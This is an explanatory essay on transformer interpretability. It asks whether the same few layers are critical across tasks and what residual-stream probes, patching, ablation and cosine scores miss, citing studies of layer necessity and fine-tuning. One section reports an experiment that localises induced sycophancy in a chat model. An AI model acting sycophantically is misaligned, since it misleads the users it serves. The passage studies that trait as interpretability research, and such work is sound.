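# Whether the same few transformer layers matter across tasks, and what residual-stream measurements miss

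## Layers, attention heads and the residual stream

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Much of the work on language models is localisation, which means finding the parts of a model that do a given job. These models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design but different learned weights. Some researchers suspect that the same few layers are essential to tasks with little in common, such as recalling where a monument stands and inferring what a person feels. Many measurements are taken from the residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Because this vector sums so many contributions, measuring it may not reveal which layers matter most. Testing either idea requires knowing fairly precisely what a single layer does.

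### One prompt through the model

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a competent model continues with "Paris". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Models split text differently, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. This vector has 4,096 entries in Gaperon, the 32-layer model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). At the start, the vector at "Tower" contains no information about "Eiffel", because the same token would get the same embedding in a sentence about chess.

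Layer 0 changes that with its first half, an attention sublayer made up of attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights only to that position and earlier ones. It transforms a copy of the vector at each of those positions and adds the weighted sum of the copies to the vector at the current position. Information from "Eiffel" can reach "Tower" in this way. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call moving information the fundamental action of attention heads.

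The second half of the layer is the MLP block, a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately. It can therefore respond to the combination "Eiffel Tower" only if attention has already put information about both words at one position. Layer 1 then repeats both steps with its own weights, starting from the updated vectors, and each later layer does the same.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at each position by an unembedding matrix. This produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The prediction for the next token comes from the final position, here "of", which is the only one with access to the whole prompt. An attention head in some layer therefore has to move any information about the monument computed at the position of "Tower" to the final position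 before it can affect the answer. To produce a longer text, the model appends the chosen token and runs again.

### The residual stream as a sum

Each sublayer adds its output to the vector it finds and leaves the old content in place. For one token position, the rule is

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where h_l is the vector after layer l, a_l is what the attention sublayer adds and m_l is what the MLP block adds. Layer numbers start at 0, so h_(−1) is the embedding that enters layer 0. The running vector h is the residual stream, and each addition to it is a write. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

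h_l = h_(−1) + (a_0 + m_0) + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_l + m_l)

At any depth, the residual stream is the embedding plus everything earlier components have added. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that layers use to influence one another and that does no processing itself. Each addition remains in the stream unless a later component adds something that cancels it.

The formula leaves out the normalisation that each sublayer in current models first applies to the vector it reads, to control its scale. *Weight Patching* (2026) includes this step in its equations, where a_l = Attn_l(Norm(h_(l−1))). In the GPT-2 and Phi families, the MLP block reads the stream after attention has written to it, whereas in the Pythia family the two sublayers read the same input and run in parallel, as Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark explain in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). In both designs,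 each layer adds a total of a_l + m_l to the stream.

The attention term is itself a sum. The usual description of attention hides this, because it joins the results of all H heads into one long vector and multiplies that by a single output matrix O. If one cuts O into blocks, one for each head, ordinary matrix multiplication gives

[r_0, r_1, …, r_(H−1)] · O = r_0 O_0 + r_1 O_1 + … + r_(H−1) O_(H−1)

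Here r_k is the result of head k and r_k O_k is the write of head k. The result, in turn, is the mixture described earlier. If x_j is the normalised vector that the head reads at position j, and α_j the weight it gives to that position, then at position i

r_k = (α_0 x_0 + α_1 x_1 + … + α_i x_i) · V_k

with V_k a learned matrix belonging to the head. The rewriting is exact, and it allows researchers to treat each head as a separate component with its own write. The MLP block splits up in the same manner, into one fixed output vector for each of its neurons, scaled by how strongly that neuron responds.

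The logits are a linear function of the last stream vector, so they can also be written as a sum in which every head and every MLP block has its own term, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) do in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. If one sets aside the final normalisation, that term is the component's direct contribution to the score of "Paris". A head in layer 5 also has indirect effects, because later layers read a stream that contains its output. A head can easily have a tiny direct contribution and a large total effect, for example by supplying information that a later MLP block uses.

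We can measure units of several sizes. The stream vector h_l contains everything up to layer l, a layer's write is the sum of the writes from its heads and MLP block, and a head's write comes from that head alone. There are many more of the smaller units. Each model that Li and Subramani study in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) has between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in total. The larger units are sums of the smaller ones, and a sum doesn't show which component wrote what.

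### Probing, patching and ablation

To test whether an activation contains some information, a researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activation as its input. For example, one might record the stream vector at the last token of several hundred landmark names, label each vector with the landmark's country, fit a linear classifier to most of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy means that the country can be recovered from the vector, but not that the model uses it. Ferrando and colleagues stress this limit and also note that a probe may learn the task itself from its training examples. A common safeguard is to train a second probe on randomised labels and compare the two. The logit lens is a related technique that needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector and lists the tokens that score highest. Like probing,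 it is observational and doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

Activation patching is an intervention that tests whether a given activation can change the output. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the researcher runs the model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and saves its activations, then runs it on the same sentence about the Colosseum, where the answer should be "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with its saved counterpart from the first run. If the output moves towards "Paris", the saved activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the rest of the model could use it.

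The choice of prompts determines what an activation patching experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give several variations on a sentence about the Colosseum. Patching from a sentence about the Louvre traces information about the landmark, patching from an Italian version traces information about the language, and changing "the city of" to "the country of" traces which attribute the model looks up. The experiment misses components that behave the same way on both prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

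The direction of patching also matters. Copying activations from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether those activations are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the behaviour needs the activations that were replaced. Neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching the residual stream first and then moving to smaller units.

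Ablation removes a component's contribution to the residual stream to test whether the model's output depends on it. Zero ablation replaces the contribution with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another input. Resample ablation is therefore the same operation as patching from a wrong-answer run. As *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, deleting a contribution from the stream also removes it from the input of every later layer, so ablation changes more than the component's direct effect on the logits. Later components may make up for part of the loss, which *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) investigates.

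Zero ablation of a whole layer is called a layer bypass. The terms a_l and m_l drop out, so h_l equals h_(l−1) and the next layer receives the stream unchanged by layer l. A layer is critical, or load-bearing, for a task if bypassing it lowers performance on that task far more than bypassing a typical layer does.

Ablation is less selective than a well-designed patch. The activations for the Colosseum prompt encode the landmark's identity, that the text is English, and that it states a fact about a location. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ablation will affect the model if the removed activations matter for any of these. A layer that handles English syntax might therefore look critical for geography, arithmetic and emotion, even if it contains nothing specific to them.

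Researchers often combine these operations to find a circuit, a small set of connected components that they consider causally responsible for a behaviour. They usually test whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour and whether the circuit alone can reproduce it. Li and Subramani argue that a circuit should also be specific, meaning that removing it should harm its own task more than it harms others. A component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task, in which case its importance is weak evidence of how the model performs that particular task. The same could be true of a layer.

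### Two separate claims

The first claim, which is about the model, is that a small number of layers are critical for many seemingly unrelated tasks. Published versions are mostly narrower or less direct. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) argue that mathematical reasoning depends on a few critical layers, and that factual recall depends on those layers less. This would make the layers specialised, which counts against a set that serves all tasks equally. The blog post *LLM Neuroanatomy II* is closer to the broad version. It describes a search for a block of middle layers worth running twice. The search used hard mathematics questions and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. A single block can do well on both tests only if its layers affect both skills.

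A rival view is that layers matter because of the stage of processing they carry out. Lad and colleagues hypothesise four stages: assembling tokens into words and names, building up features of the text, forming a prediction, and sharpening it. If that is roughly right, the early layers would be critical for nearly every task, since every task needs its words assembled. The claim that the same few layers matter across tasks would then be true but unsurprising. It would be more interesting if the shared layers did more than this preparation, but a drop in benchmark scores alone cannot establish that.

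The second claim is that probing or patching the residual stream is too coarse to reveal such layers, even if they exist. This claim stems from the sum in the formula above. Elhage and colleagues call the stream a bottleneck because a great many neurons communicate through comparatively few dimensions. They expected such activations to be unusually hard to interpret, so they studied the connections between components and avoided analysing the stream directly. Their argument is only about this difficulty, and separate evidence is needed to show that it hides a shared set of critical layers.

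The same few layers could matter across tasks without residual-stream measurements missing them, and the measurements could be unable to detect shared layers even if there are none. Suppose that layer 14 brings the decisive information to the final position in task after task. Patching the stream at that position would have little effect just before layer 14 and a large effect just after it, and the pattern would repeat across tasks, so the measurements would reveal the shared layer. Now suppose instead that every task relies on different layers. Stream measurements might still be too coarse to have picked out a shared set if there had been one. A researcher who probes the stream, finds no sign of shared layers and blames the method has not shown that shared layers exist or that the method would miss them.

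Layer bypass avoids part of this problem because it removes a layer's write and measures the model's performance without decoding the residual stream. But two tasks may both depend on layer 14 and use different attention heads within it, so a shared layer does not guarantee a shared mechanism.

### What depends on the answer

Several practical techniques rest on assumptions about where computation happens. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys many of them. One is monitoring, in which a probe flags faulty reasoning steps so that the model can redo them. A probe that reads the residual stream at one layer has access only to what earlier components have written. If the decisive computation happens in a later layer, the stream may not yet contain any sign of the fault when the probe reads it.

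Model editing usually locates the components that carry a fact, then rewrites their weights. Some safety interventions similarly find heads or neurons associated with harmful output and suppress them. Both work best when the located parts serve one purpose, and Li and Subramani name both as applications that assume this kind of modularity. If the components that hold the Eiffel Tower's location also take part in arithmetic, an edit that changes the location to Rome may also cause arithmetic errors.

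Pruning depends on the opposite judgement, that a part is dispensable. Engineers skip layers that seem redundant to save computation, or store the weights of robust layers at lower numerical precision. A single good benchmark is enough to identify the layers to protect if the same few are critical for every task. Otherwise, a layer that seems unimportant on a test of general knowledge may be critical for solving a mathematics problem.

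## What measurements of the residual stream record

When researchers probe or patch h_l, they measure a running total. A good result at layer 20 shows that the information was there by then, but any layer from 0 to 20 could have supplied it.

### Why the curves rise and level off

Suppose a researcher trains one probe per layer to read the landmark's country from the stream at the final position. Accuracy starts at chance, since the embedding of "of" is the same for every landmark. It rises as attention heads bring information about the landmark to that position and MLP blocks turn it into a form that a linear classifier can separate. It then tends to level off, because the information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, and a probe that is nearly always right has little room to improve. If accuracy is flat from layer 18 to layer 30, those layers may therefore be adding nothing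 about geography.

Patching the final position produces a curve with the same endpoints in any transformer. The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts both end in "of", so copying the embedding at that position changes nothing. Copying the stream after the last layer replaces everything the unembedding matrix receives there, so the model must predict exactly what it predicted on the Eiffel Tower prompt. The effect must rise from nothing to complete success somewhere in between, as it would if someone patched the stream to find where a model infers an emotion. We learn from the experiment where the rise happens and how abrupt it is. A jump between h_13 and h_14 points to what layer 14 writes to the stream.

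At an earlier position, the curve usually falls in later layers instead, because a patch there stops working once attention heads have copied the information to later positions. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example in which GPT-2 Small should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the answer should be "John". Patching the residual stream at this second name in the early layers flips the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final position.

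Nanda stresses that the stream patch tracks information about the second name and doesn't show what the model computes with it. The model might detect the repeated name at the name's own position and send that result to the end, or it might send the name itself and check for repetition there. Both mechanisms would produce the same curve, so the stream patch can't distinguish them. Work on individual heads supports the first mechanism in GPT-2 Small.

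### Recovering what one layer wrote

Subtracting neighbouring states removes everything that earlier layers contributed:

h_l − h_(l−1) = a_l + m_l

Subtracting the residual stream before a layer from the stream after it gives that layer's exact contribution and requires no training. In models that run attention before the MLP block, also recording the stream between the two separates the attention output a_l from the MLP output m_l. Single layers can therefore be studied even though the stream is cumulative. Subtracting probe scores instead of vectors is riskier. If accuracy rises from 60% at layer 12 to 85% at layer 13, layer 13 may have supplied new information or only made existing information easier for a linear classifier to read.

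The heads are harder to separate. In a 32-layer model, the last stream vector is a sum of 65 vectors, even before the attention terms are split into heads. Infinitely many sets of writes could add up to the same vector, so h_l alone isn't enough to identify the actual set. If the output matrix O is square and invertible, multiplying a_l by the inverse of O recovers the result of every head. Researchers usually get head-level scores in a simpler way, by recording each head while the model runs.

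An invented example shows what the sum can hide. Take an attention sublayer with four heads, and measure how far each head's write points along the answer direction, meaning the direction that raises the score of "Paris" relative to "Rome". Suppose that the heads contribute +3.0, −1.2, −0.9 and −0.7. Projection onto a direction is linear, so the sublayer as a whole contributes

3.0 − 1.2 − 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2

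If the MLP block adds nothing along this direction, the layer appears to add 0.2. A layer with one weak head and three inactive ones would give the same measurement. Layer bypass wouldn't necessarily distinguish the two layers either. Removing all four heads lowers the direct contribution by only 0.2, whereas removing the first head alone lowers it by 3.0.

The value 0.2 is the correct net contribution, and later layers never receive the four writes separately, but it is a poor measure of how much the heads do. The writes may also cancel along the answer direction while adding up along other directions. In that case the layer's write is large, and a later layer could turn it into a large effect on the answer.

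### Averaging over prompts and positions

Heads can cancel each other out within a single run, and averaging over many runs hides further information. For example, if a head raises the score of the right answer by 4 on 5% of prompts and has no effect on the rest, its average effect is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, the same as a head that adds 0.2 on every prompt. The first head may be essential to some rare task, while the second may have a mild general effect that no task needs.

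Rare mechanisms of this kind are plausible. Nanda describes a model as a mass of circuits, most of which don't matter on most inputs, and notes that GPT-2 Small has neurons for the footer of Etsy's terms and conditions. A small sample may miss such a component. If a head acts on 5% of prompts, the chance that it acts on none of ten random prompts is 0.95^10, or about 60%. It takes 59 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. Testing each task separately also helps, because the prompts the head acts on may all belong to one task that makes up 5% of a mixed benchmark.

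Averaging over token positions dilutes effects in a similar way. Suppose that a layer brings the decisive information to the last of 50 positions and scores 0.30 there on some measure of change, but only 0.01 at each of the other 49. Its average is 0.016, so a layer that scores 0.02 at every position would rank higher.

The model itself sums over heads, so separating their contributions requires measurements inside the layer. Researchers choose whether to average over positions and prompts. If they keep the individual values, they can examine the spread, the maximum or a breakdown by task.

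### Cosine similarity as a score for layers

A popular way of ranking layers uses nothing but the stream before and after each one. *ShortGPT* (2024), a paper on making models smaller by removing layers, introduced it under the name Block Influence:

score_l = 1 − mean of (h_(l−1) · h_l) / (|h_(l−1)| |h_l|)

*ShortGPT* scores each layer as one minus the cosine of the angle between the layer's input and output, with the cosine averaged over prompts and positions. A layer that leaves the direction of the residual stream unchanged scores 0. *ShortGPT* treats low-scoring layers as less important, and reports that removing a higher-scoring layer does more damage.

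*Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, because dot products tend to be larger in deeper layers and Euclidean distances smaller in early ones, so either measure would favour some depths because of scale. Cosine similarity also selected the same layers for removal whichever training data the researchers used. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) still uses the method, labelling layers "idle" when the similarity exceeds 95%.

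A layer can add a large vector to the stream and still leave it 95% similar to what it was before. At that similarity, a vector added at right angles is about a third as long as the stream itself. Even a much smaller addition can strongly affect a later layer. Suppose that the stream has length 100 and a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The cosine is 100/√(100² + 10²), or about 0.995, so the score (one minus the cosine) is only 0.005. But if a neuron in a later MLP block has input weights that point along the added vector, its input rises from zero to its full response to that vector, because the other directions in the stream don't affect it. The cosine misses this because it measures the change relative to the whole stream.

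Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this point in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. For any labelled dataset without repeated inputs, and any positive score however small, one can construct a transformer that answers every example correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score. Removing that layer makes the transformer get every example wrong. This happens because later layers amplify the tiny change this layer makes, which the authors call a snowball effect, while the other layers get high scores by making large changes in dimensions that don't affect the answer.

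A constructed model proves only that the score can fail. The same paper therefore removed layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, leaving out the first two and last two as obvious outliers, and compared the change in accuracy with the cosine score on ten datasets. If the score were reliable, the correlation would be close to −1. It was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo has a low score, yet removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average and reduced the model to chance on one set of science questions.

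The choice of measure also affects how much a layer's importance seems to depend on the task. By accuracy, the better measure, a layer's importance varied greatly between tasks. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and about 1% on a set of programming problems. Layers 8 and 16 were still critical overall, so the tasks did share some important layers. Cosine scores vary little between datasets, which had led earlier researchers to conclude that a layer's importance hardly depends on the task.

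Cosine scoring is still used partly because it is fast. Hinostroza and colleagues needed about nine minutes to choose a quarter of the layers of Llama-3-8B for removal with cosine scores, and 4.6 hours with accuracy. Cosine scores have some value as a quick guide to pruning, but they are weak evidence that a layer does little.

### Smaller writes in the second half

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, combined several stream measurements with interventions. They ran their main experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and repeated the analysis on other models, including the Qwen 3 family. They first measured the length of each layer's write relative to that of the stream it enters, |a_l + m_l| / |h_(l−1)|.

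This ratio should fall gradually even if every layer's write is the same size, because the stream grows as writes accumulate. If all writes had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, the ratio at layer l would be roughly 1/√l, or 0.32 at the tenth layer and 0.16 at the fortieth. Csordás and colleagues instead observed that the ratio stays fairly steady through the first half of the layers, drops sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rises in the last few layers. The stream's gradual growth doesn't explain the sharp drop.

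They also measured the cosine between each layer's write and the stream it enters, which is different from the pruning score. A negative value suggests that the layer erases content, a positive value that it strengthens content already there, and a value near zero that it writes something new. Layers in much of the first half of the model tended to erase content, and those in the second half to strengthen it. They warn that this reading may not hold if the model packs many overlapping features into the same dimensions. The measure would also miss a new feature if the layer erased another while writing it.

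The researchers then tested what the smaller writes do by skipping a layer and recording how much each later layer's write changed. They took the maximum over positions and prompts rather than the mean, reasoning that the model might need some later layers only rarely. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers wrote, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one. When they skipped layers only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later predictions, the second half barely mattered, apart from a few layers at the top.

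They interpret this to mean that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half adjusts the probabilities of the next token. The logit lens results fit this interpretation, since the predictions began to converge on the model's final output near the same midpoint. So the finding that later layers contribute less is about the relative size of their writes and their influence on other computations, and it doesn't imply that the model can produce the current token without them. Ten mathematics problems are also a narrow basis for a claim about all tasks, even with the maximum in place of the mean.

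### Where a probe reads a trait and where the model needs it

The layer where a probe works best can also be some distance from the layers that behaviour depends on. In an exploratory 2026 experiment, a researcher used pairs of system prompts to switch sycophancy, agreeableness and risk-seeking on and off in a 28-layer chat model. The researcher then trained a probe at each layer to tell the two conditions apart. The probes did this best at layer 21 for sycophancy and at layer 20 for the other two traits.

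To find out which components the behaviour needed, the researcher stored one at a time at 2-bit precision, which damages it severely, and tested which of two answers the model preferred. This damage might make the model worse at everything, so the researcher subtracted the loss on matched science questions. For sycophancy, the attention sublayer of layer 14, about six layers before the best probes, stood out with an excess loss of 25 points.

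The figure of six layers is approximate. The largest excess loss, 28 points, came from damaging the MLP block of layer 18, only three layers before the sycophancy probe's peak. Sycophantic answers fell by 53 points, from 97% to 44%, while the science score fell by 25 points. Agreeableness and risk-seeking scores did not fall more than the control at any layer, so the experiment found no causal location for them. It used one random seed and about 150 test items per score.

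A gap in this direction is expected because the residual stream is a running total. If layer 14 supplies something the behaviour requires, later layers can build on it and make the trait easier to read, so the probe will peak after layer 14. Someone who used the probe to decide which layers to protect from compression would choose 20 and 21 and might damage the attention sublayers in the middle of the network. A probe for syntax in the same model peaked at layer 2, and damage late in the network left the signal intact, as it should if the relevant computation happens earlier.

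### What the stream can reveal

Despite these problems, measuring the residual stream is the right way to answer some questions, because later layers receive all their input from it. Steering also usually acts on the stream, by adding a chosen vector to h_l during a run so that every later layer receives the altered state. Measuring single heads can be too narrow to show which information is available to the rest of the model, or whether changing that information changes the output.

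The most extensive recent case for this approach comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for contents of the stream that a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in h_l at one position would alter the last stream vector at that position and later ones. These sensitivities form a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over positions and a thousand prompts:

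J_l = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(l, t), with t′ ≥ t

They then multiplied a stream vector by J_l and applied the model's usual normalisation and unembedding to get a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model more likely to produce, now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J_l is the identity matrix, which assumes that directions mean the same thing at every depth. That assumption works well near the end of the model and poorly in earlier layers.

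Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the stream's component along the "spider" direction with one along "ant", the answer became "6", which shows that the model uses this content. Similar swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of trials across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step.

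Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the content that a few lens directions can express at once, and found that it accounts for at most 10% of the variance of activations. In one test, they split vectors for whole concepts into a J-space part, with 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They scaled both parts to the same size and tried to use each to change which item the model said it was thinking of. The J-space part brought the intended item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, and the remainder did so in 5%. Measures that mostly reflect the rest of the stream, such as cosine similarity, could easily miss changes in the J-space.

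Information can be present in the residual stream without the model using it for the task at hand. In one experiment, a model read Spanish passages and had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts for all three tasks. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the stream changed the language and author the model named, but the continuation remained fluent Spanish. The same information at the same depths therefore had a causal role in the first two tasks but not in the third.

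The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, like percentages. The shared representations appeared from about 38 to about 92. The readouts were mostly noise before that band and mainly reflected the next token after it. Because the band covers more than half of the model, it is evidence that many tasks share a common format, but not that a few layers are critical. The band's lower edge is uncertain because the researchers can't rule out that the lens misses content in early layers. The lens also names only concepts that correspond to a single token.

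Residual-stream measurements could not show which components carry this shared content between positions, so Gurnee and colleagues examined the weights of individual attention heads. They selected the 1% of heads in the band that copied J-space directions most strongly and faithfully. In one test, they planted a concept in the stream and asked the model whether it noticed an inserted thought. Removing the selected heads reduced the rate at which the model reported the right concept from 54% to 9%. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did not reduce it.

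## Removing whole layers

Bypassing a layer usually raises the model's loss on a task. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, call this rise the layer's necessity. For layer l and task t,

N(l, t) = L(model without l, t) − L(model, t)

where L is the model's loss on the task, which is low when the model gives high probability to the right tokens.

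### Measuring necessity

The researcher runs the intact model on a set of examples and records its average loss. She then bypasses layer 0, so that the embeddings go straight into layer 1, runs the same examples again and subtracts the first loss from the second. She restores layer 0, bypasses layer 1, and continues this way through the model. She doesn't retrain the model, so the other layers don't adapt to the missing one. A 32-layer model needs 33 runs per task, including the intact one.

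If the intact model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, and removing layer 14 lowers it to 0.2, then the usual loss for a token, −ln p, rises by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. That increase is the necessity of layer 14 on this prompt. A score near zero means the model does about as well without the layer, and a negative score means it does better. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so an average necessity of 1.39 multiplies perplexity by four.

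In 2024, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi called a layer a "cornerstone layer" if removing it alone makes a model's performance collapse. Their method drew on the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a player's contribution over many combinations of the other players. Here the players are layers. Abbes and colleagues summarise the result as early layers being dominant. If cornerstone layers are a general feature of transformers, they should also appear in newer models, on other tasks and under other scoring methods.

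### The spike at layer 0

Abbes and colleagues measured necessity in ten transformers from the Qwen3 and Llama families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. Their ten tasks cover programming, school mathematics, reading comprehension, long documents, general knowledge, science and common sense. Averaged across the models, layer 0 accounted for 62% of the necessity summed over all layers, ranging from 32% in Llama-3.2-1B to 94% in Qwen3-1.7B.

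In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 0's share was 54%, while the other 31 layers averaged about 1.5% each. That makes layer 0 roughly 36 times as necessary as the average other layer. So the early dominance in the cornerstone result holds up, at least when measuring loss.

Layer 0 is always in the top group, but the other members vary by task, a pattern Abbes and colleagues call "scattered". The typical top layers are 0, 1, 2, 7, 14 and 31 in Llama-3.1-8B; 0, 6, 8, 17, 29 and 30 in Qwen3-14B; and 0, 13 to 19, 35 and 73 in Llama-3.1-70B.

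Smaller models show the same spike. In *AutoCompress*, Thorat (2026) zeroed the layers of GPT-2-style models in turn and measured the squared change in the output. Layer 0 scored 67 times as high as the next layer in models with 6 and 16 layers, and 13.7 times as high in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. Despite the lower ratio in GPT-2 Medium, the much larger models of Abbes and colleagues give little support for the idea that the spike fades as models grow, since layer 0 still had 61% of the total necessity in Llama-3.1-70B.

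*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (Wietrzykowski, 2026) reports a far more extreme profile for SmolLM2-135M, a very small model with 30 layers, tested on ten English sentences. Disabling layer 11 raised perplexity by 63,419%, from 22.6 to about 14,400, a rise in loss of about 6.5. Disabling layer 17 lowered perplexity by 0.6%. Wietrzykowski calls layer 17 an "anti-layer" because the model did slightly better without its trained weights, but so small a difference on ten sentences doesn't show that the layer does harm.

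In this experiment, Wietrzykowski replaced each layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights rather than bypassing the layer. The altered layer therefore still wrote to the stream, and its output may have done more harm than writing nothing. Layers 0 and 29 have only one neighbour each, so their listed score of 0.0 apparently means that the procedure didn't apply to them, yet the paper classes both as redundant. Other results in the paper are evidence against that label. Random noise in the weights of layer 29 raised perplexity to 1,289, and noise in layer 0 raised it to 38.6. When Wietrzykowski set nine redundant layers to zero together, perplexity passed 15 million. The paper's table labels exactly nine layers redundant, including layers 0 and 29, so the loss of layer 0 may have caused much of the increase.

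### How far the top layers agree between tasks

A model's typical top layers don't tell us whether different tasks depend on the same ones. For Qwen3-32B, Abbes and colleagues give the eight most necessary of the 64 layers for each task:

| Task | What it tests | Eight most necessary layers |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Programming | 0, 1, 6, 45, 46, 47, 48, 63 |
| MBPP | Programming | 0, 1, 6, 40, 53, 54, 60, 61 |
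| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0, 1, 6, 48, 50, 52, 60, 61 |
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 0, 1, 6, 38, 48, 52, 60, 61 |
| LongBench | Long documents | 0, 1, 4, 5, 6, 53, 60, 61 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0, 1, 2, 6, 35, 53, 62, 63 |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 0, 1, 2, 6, 35, 54, 60, 61 |
| ARC | School science | 0, 1, 2, 6, 35, 54, 60, 61 |
| WinoGrande | Common sense | 0, 1, 6, 41, 42, 44, 52, 62 |
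| PIQA | Physical common sense | 0, 6, 41, 44, 52, 54, 60, 63 |

Layers 0 and 6 are on all ten lists, and layer 1 is on nine. The next most common are layer 60, on seven lists, and layer 61, on six. Two lists share 4.3 layers on average, compared with one if each list were eight layers chosen at random. Most of that overlap comes from layers 0, 1 and 6, but without them two lists still share about 1.5 of their remaining five or so layers, compared with 0.4 by chance.

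In this model, a few layers appear on every task's list, and the lists agree less closely on the rest. That looser agreement doesn't follow the tasks' subject matter very well. Both programming tests ask for short Python programs, but their lists share only the few layers common to every task. The lists for mathematics and reading comprehension share seven of eight layers. The two science tests have identical lists, as expected.

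These ranks call for some caution because they come without scores. Layer 0 alone has 60% of the total necessity in Qwen3-32B, which leaves 40% for the other 63 layers, so the gap between the eighth- and ninth-ranked layers could be tiny. A different sample of questions might reorder the lower ranks. The ranks also come from only one model.

Comparing whole profiles instead of top-eight lists doesn't settle the matter. Abbes and colleagues treat each task's scores as a vector with one entry per layer and compute the cosine similarity between tasks. For Qwen3-32B even the least similar pair scores 0.952, which sounds like near-perfect agreement. But imagine two tasks that each put 60% of their necessity on layer 0 and spread the other 40% evenly over eight layers, with no layer in common apart from layer 0. The cosine would be

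0.6² / (0.6² + 8 × 0.05²) = 0.36 / 0.38 ≈ 0.947

A similarity of 0.95 is therefore compatible with complete disagreement about every layer except the first.

### The layers that fine-tuning changes

Some researchers call a layer important for a different reason, namely that training on a new task changes it a lot. Abbes and colleagues name this property plasticity. They fine-tuned each model on each task with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition ΔW to them. The plasticity of a layer is the size of its addition:

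P(l, t) = ‖ΔW_l‖

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

In Qwen3-8B, which has layers 0 to 35, layers 33 and 34 were among the five most changed on nine of the ten tasks. Someone who measured only plasticity would also conclude that the same few layers matter across tasks, but would identify layers at the opposite end of the model from those identified by measuring necessity.

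Abbes and colleagues ranked the layers by each of the two properties and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are reversed. Averaged over tasks, the correlation was −0.62 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.30 in Qwen3-8B, and it was negative in all eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning of the same eight models also gave negative correlations, so LoRA itself isn't the cause. Leaving layer 0 out of both rankings moved the average for these models only from −0.39 to −0.35, so the spike isn't the only cause either.

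Part of their explanation is curvature, meaning how sharply the loss rises as a layer's weights move away from their trained values. Bypass is a very large move, so it costs most where curvature is high. Fine-tuning makes a smaller move towards a nearby minimum. For a single weight with gradient g and curvature c, the best step has a size of about

|g| / c

With a gradient of 1, a weight with curvature 10 moves by 0.1 and a weight with curvature 0.5 moves by 2. High curvature therefore raises necessity and lowers plasticity. The measurements fit this account in the transformers tested, although they rely on Fisher information, a crude stand-in for curvature. Late layers also influence the output more directly, so fine-tuning them can change answers without disturbing what earlier layers compute.

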